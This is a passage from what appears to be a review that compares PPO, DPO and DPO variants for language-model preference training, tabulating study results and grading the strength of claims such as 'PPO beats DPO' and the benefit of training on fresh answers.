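| Values of $\beta$ tried | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
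| Learning rate | One value | One value for each of its two networks |
| Batch size | Searched | Searched |
| Changes to the algorithm | Iterative version | Three added techniques |
| Length of training | Two passes on dialogue and one on code | Five passes on dialogue and 16 on code, keeping the best checkpoint on validation data |

The team put more work into making PPO succeed than DPO, although they did search batch sizes for DPO, clean its data and add an iterative version. The lowest $\beta$ they tried for DPO was 0.05, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that 0.003 worked best on another Llama model. That value might not suit Llama 2, but we can't tell from a search that stops at 0.05.

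The $\beta$ experiments do help show whether the dialogue result could be luck. PPO scored between 0.629 and 0.720 across its four values of $\beta$, and DPO between 0.597 and 0.611 across its three, so the worst PPO run still beat the best DPO run. These aren't repeats with different seeds, but they make it unlikely that the whole gap came from one lucky run.

### Direct comparisons from 2024 to 2026

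Other teams have found smaller or opposite differences. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, and by only 0.1 on HH-RLHF, the dataset used for Xu and colleagues' dialogue result. The two results don't contradict each other, because many of the benchmarks in that average have little to do with dialogue. Together they show that a large gain on a dialogue score may hardly affect general performance.

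In 2025, Spangher and colleagues gave PPO and an online form of DPO equal search budgets, and online DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue. This is the only direct comparison here with equal budgets, but its search grid was narrow, its models were small and its judge was unreliable.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight categories, including math, coding and writing. PPO beat DPO by 4.94 to 4.70 on SmolLM 3B, but DPO won by 6.45 to 6.23 on Llama 3.2 3B. Their scores were almost equal on a third, stronger model. Training with ORPO lowered the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12, which suggests that the settings didn't suit every method.

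The domain-shift experiments from January 2026 showed a much larger reversal. With Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT on Reddit alone, DPO led PPO by 41 points on Reddit summaries, but PPO led by 21 points on news. DPO had stayed ahead on news in Rafailov and colleagues' test of the same kind of shift.

### Separating PPO from fresh answers and a reward model

Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO can't show whether a difference in results comes from the fresh answers, the reward model or the loss. Several studies change fewer of these at once.

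| Comparison | Fresh answers | Separate source of reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and ordinary DPO | differs | differs | differs |
| PPO and Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO | differs in degree | same | differs |
| Online and offline IPO | differs | differs | same |
| Online IPO and the same data shuffled | differs | same | same |
| Online and offline DPO with one reward model | differs | same | same |
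| Online DPO and GRPO | same | same | differs |

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the IPO experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human judges and used it to label four datasets. Offline IPO trained directly on the labelled pairs. For online IPO, they trained a smaller preference model on those pairs. The language model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the better one. Both versions therefore learned from the same original labels.

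A model that moves further from its starting point can gain more, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence. Online training did better on all four datasets, with the clearest gains on summaries and helpfulness. They tuned the offline version over three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, but used one fixed set of settings for the online version. Those fixed settings came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on summaries, but on the other datasets the offline version had the tuning advantage and still did worse.

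They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on the same pairs in random order. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. The preference model's labels and the wider range of answers were therefore not enough, and the answers also had to come from a model close to the one being trained. Light shuffling did no harm, so slightly older answers still worked.

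The exception was the Chatbot Arena data, where shuffled training came close to online training. Shuffling also mattered less with a loss that simply trains the model to imitate the better of two answers. How much fresh answers help seems to depend on both the data and the loss.

Tang and colleagues used models of 770 million parameters for most of these tests, and tested on prompts from the training data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the same reward model to rank the answers for every method in their chat experiments. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

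| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO with new answers from an updated model every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

DPO scored 30 points higher when trained on fresh answers (online) than on fixed ones (offline). GRPO, a close relative of PPO, scored 8 points lower than online DPO. On Arena-Hard, online DPO beat GRPO with one judge and lost with another. In math, where a program checked the answers, offline DPO reached 53.7% on a set of 500 problems, while online DPO and GRPO both reached 58% to 59%. DPO did just as well on these problems when the model that wrote the answers was updated only every 100 steps.

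Much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO therefore probably comes from training on fresh answers, which DPO can do too. This fits Xu and colleagues' dialogue scores, where moving from ordinary to iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap to PPO. The rest of the gap could come from PPO's loss, its even fresher answers or its extra tuning.

A reward model seems to matter mainly because something has to rank the fresh answers. It could also help because, as Shi and colleagues argue, learning to score an answer can be easier than learning to write one. A study could test this by training four versions from the same model: DPO on the original pairs, DPO on fixed answers ranked by a reward model, online DPO, and PPO, the last two using that same reward model. Each step would change one part, provided that every version had its own hyperparameter search and several seeds.

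### Grades for "PPO beats DPO"

| Claim | Start | Changes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' 34B PPO model is better at APPS than their iterative DPO model | High | None | High |
| With their settings, PPO beats ordinary DPO on dialogue with Llama 2 7B, on average over seeds | High | −1 for chance | Moderate |
| With good tuning, PPO beats ordinary DPO for chat with Llama 2 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | Moderate | −1 for chance | Low |
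| PPO beats DPO when both use fresh answers and the same source of reward | Moderate | −1 for chance, −1 for disagreement | Very low |
| PPO beats DPO in general | Moderate | −1 for chance, −1 for scope, −1 for disagreement | Very low |

The APPS claim concerns two finished models, and the PPO model was ahead at all three difficulty levels. The dialogue claim also starts at a grade of high, because it specifies the settings and so doesn't depend on equal tuning. It drops one grade because nobody repeated the training with new seeds, although the runs with other values of $\beta$ suggest the methods would rank in the same order.

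The claim about good tuning needs evidence that the hyperparameter searches for both methods went far enough, and neither Xu's nor Ivison's team provides it. Both teams found the same method better, and that would raise the grade if the gaps they measured were similar. But a lead of 0.1 points on HH-RLHF is close to a tie, so the grade stays low.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO beats DPO when DPO also gets fresh answers, but Spangher and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different models, tasks and tuning, and no one has shown which difference explains the reversal. A reviewer who cared most about equal budgets might conclude that online DPO is better, at least for small models. That claim would also get a low grade, because the grid was narrow and the judge was unreliable.

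The claim that PPO beats DPO in general gets the lowest grade, very low, and would get a lower one if the scale had it. PPO has lost to DPO in several direct comparisons, some by wide margins. The claim that DPO beats PPO in general gets the same grade for the same reasons.

One claim that earns a higher grade than most of these is that, for chat and summaries, training on fresh answers beats training on fixed ones with the same loss. Tang and colleagues' evidence starts at high because the losing side had the wider search. It drops one level because the runs weren't repeated and another because a model replaced human judges. It regains one because Lanchantin and colleagues found the same thing with a different loss and a larger model. The final grade is moderate, which is higher than the grade for the claim that well-tuned PPO beats ordinary DPO.

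### Three claims about DPO variants

**SimPO beats DPO.** Raheja and Pochhi make the general claim that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO". For chat with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters, the best evidence comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who searched for settings separately for each method. This evidence starts at a grade of high. It loses one level because SimPO's small lead could be chance, and another because the team chose the settings using the test itself.

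Agreement with other studies doesn't raise the grade again. Meng and colleagues found a larger lead for SimPO, but they invented the method. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) promotes a third method, so SimPO and DPO are both baselines, and SimPO leads DPO by about 1.1 points on Arena-Hard. But that experiment reuses Meng's starting model and preference data, so it isn't a fully independent check. The grade for chat is low, meaning that SimPO may have a small lead.

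The evidence for the general claim is graded very low. SimPO scored lower than DPO on math in two studies. In *Mechanistic Analysis*, SimPO scored 4.59 to DPO's 4.70 on SmolLM 3B, but 6.62 to DPO's 6.45 on Llama 3.2 3B.

**Pairwise losses beat pointwise losses.** This claim also rests on work by Gorbatovski and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, its grade starts at high, and the losing methods had larger searches than the winners. The grade drops to moderate because the team used the test to pick settings and may have grouped the losses after seeing the scores. As a general claim, it drops another level for scope, to low, because only one team tested it and the gap nearly disappeared in some set-ups.

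**No DPO variant beats DPO.** Li found none of 19 variants significantly better than DPO, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that none is better. That stronger claim, limited to GSM8K and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, starts at moderate because the methods shared their settings. It drops one level because the sweep could easily miss a four-point lead, and another because IPO beat DPO in Li's own corrected runs, which leaves it at very low. The general version, which would have to cover many more models and tasks, is also very low. A developer can still reasonably choose DPO as a default, because that choice only requires that no variant has a dependable advantage on the task at hand.
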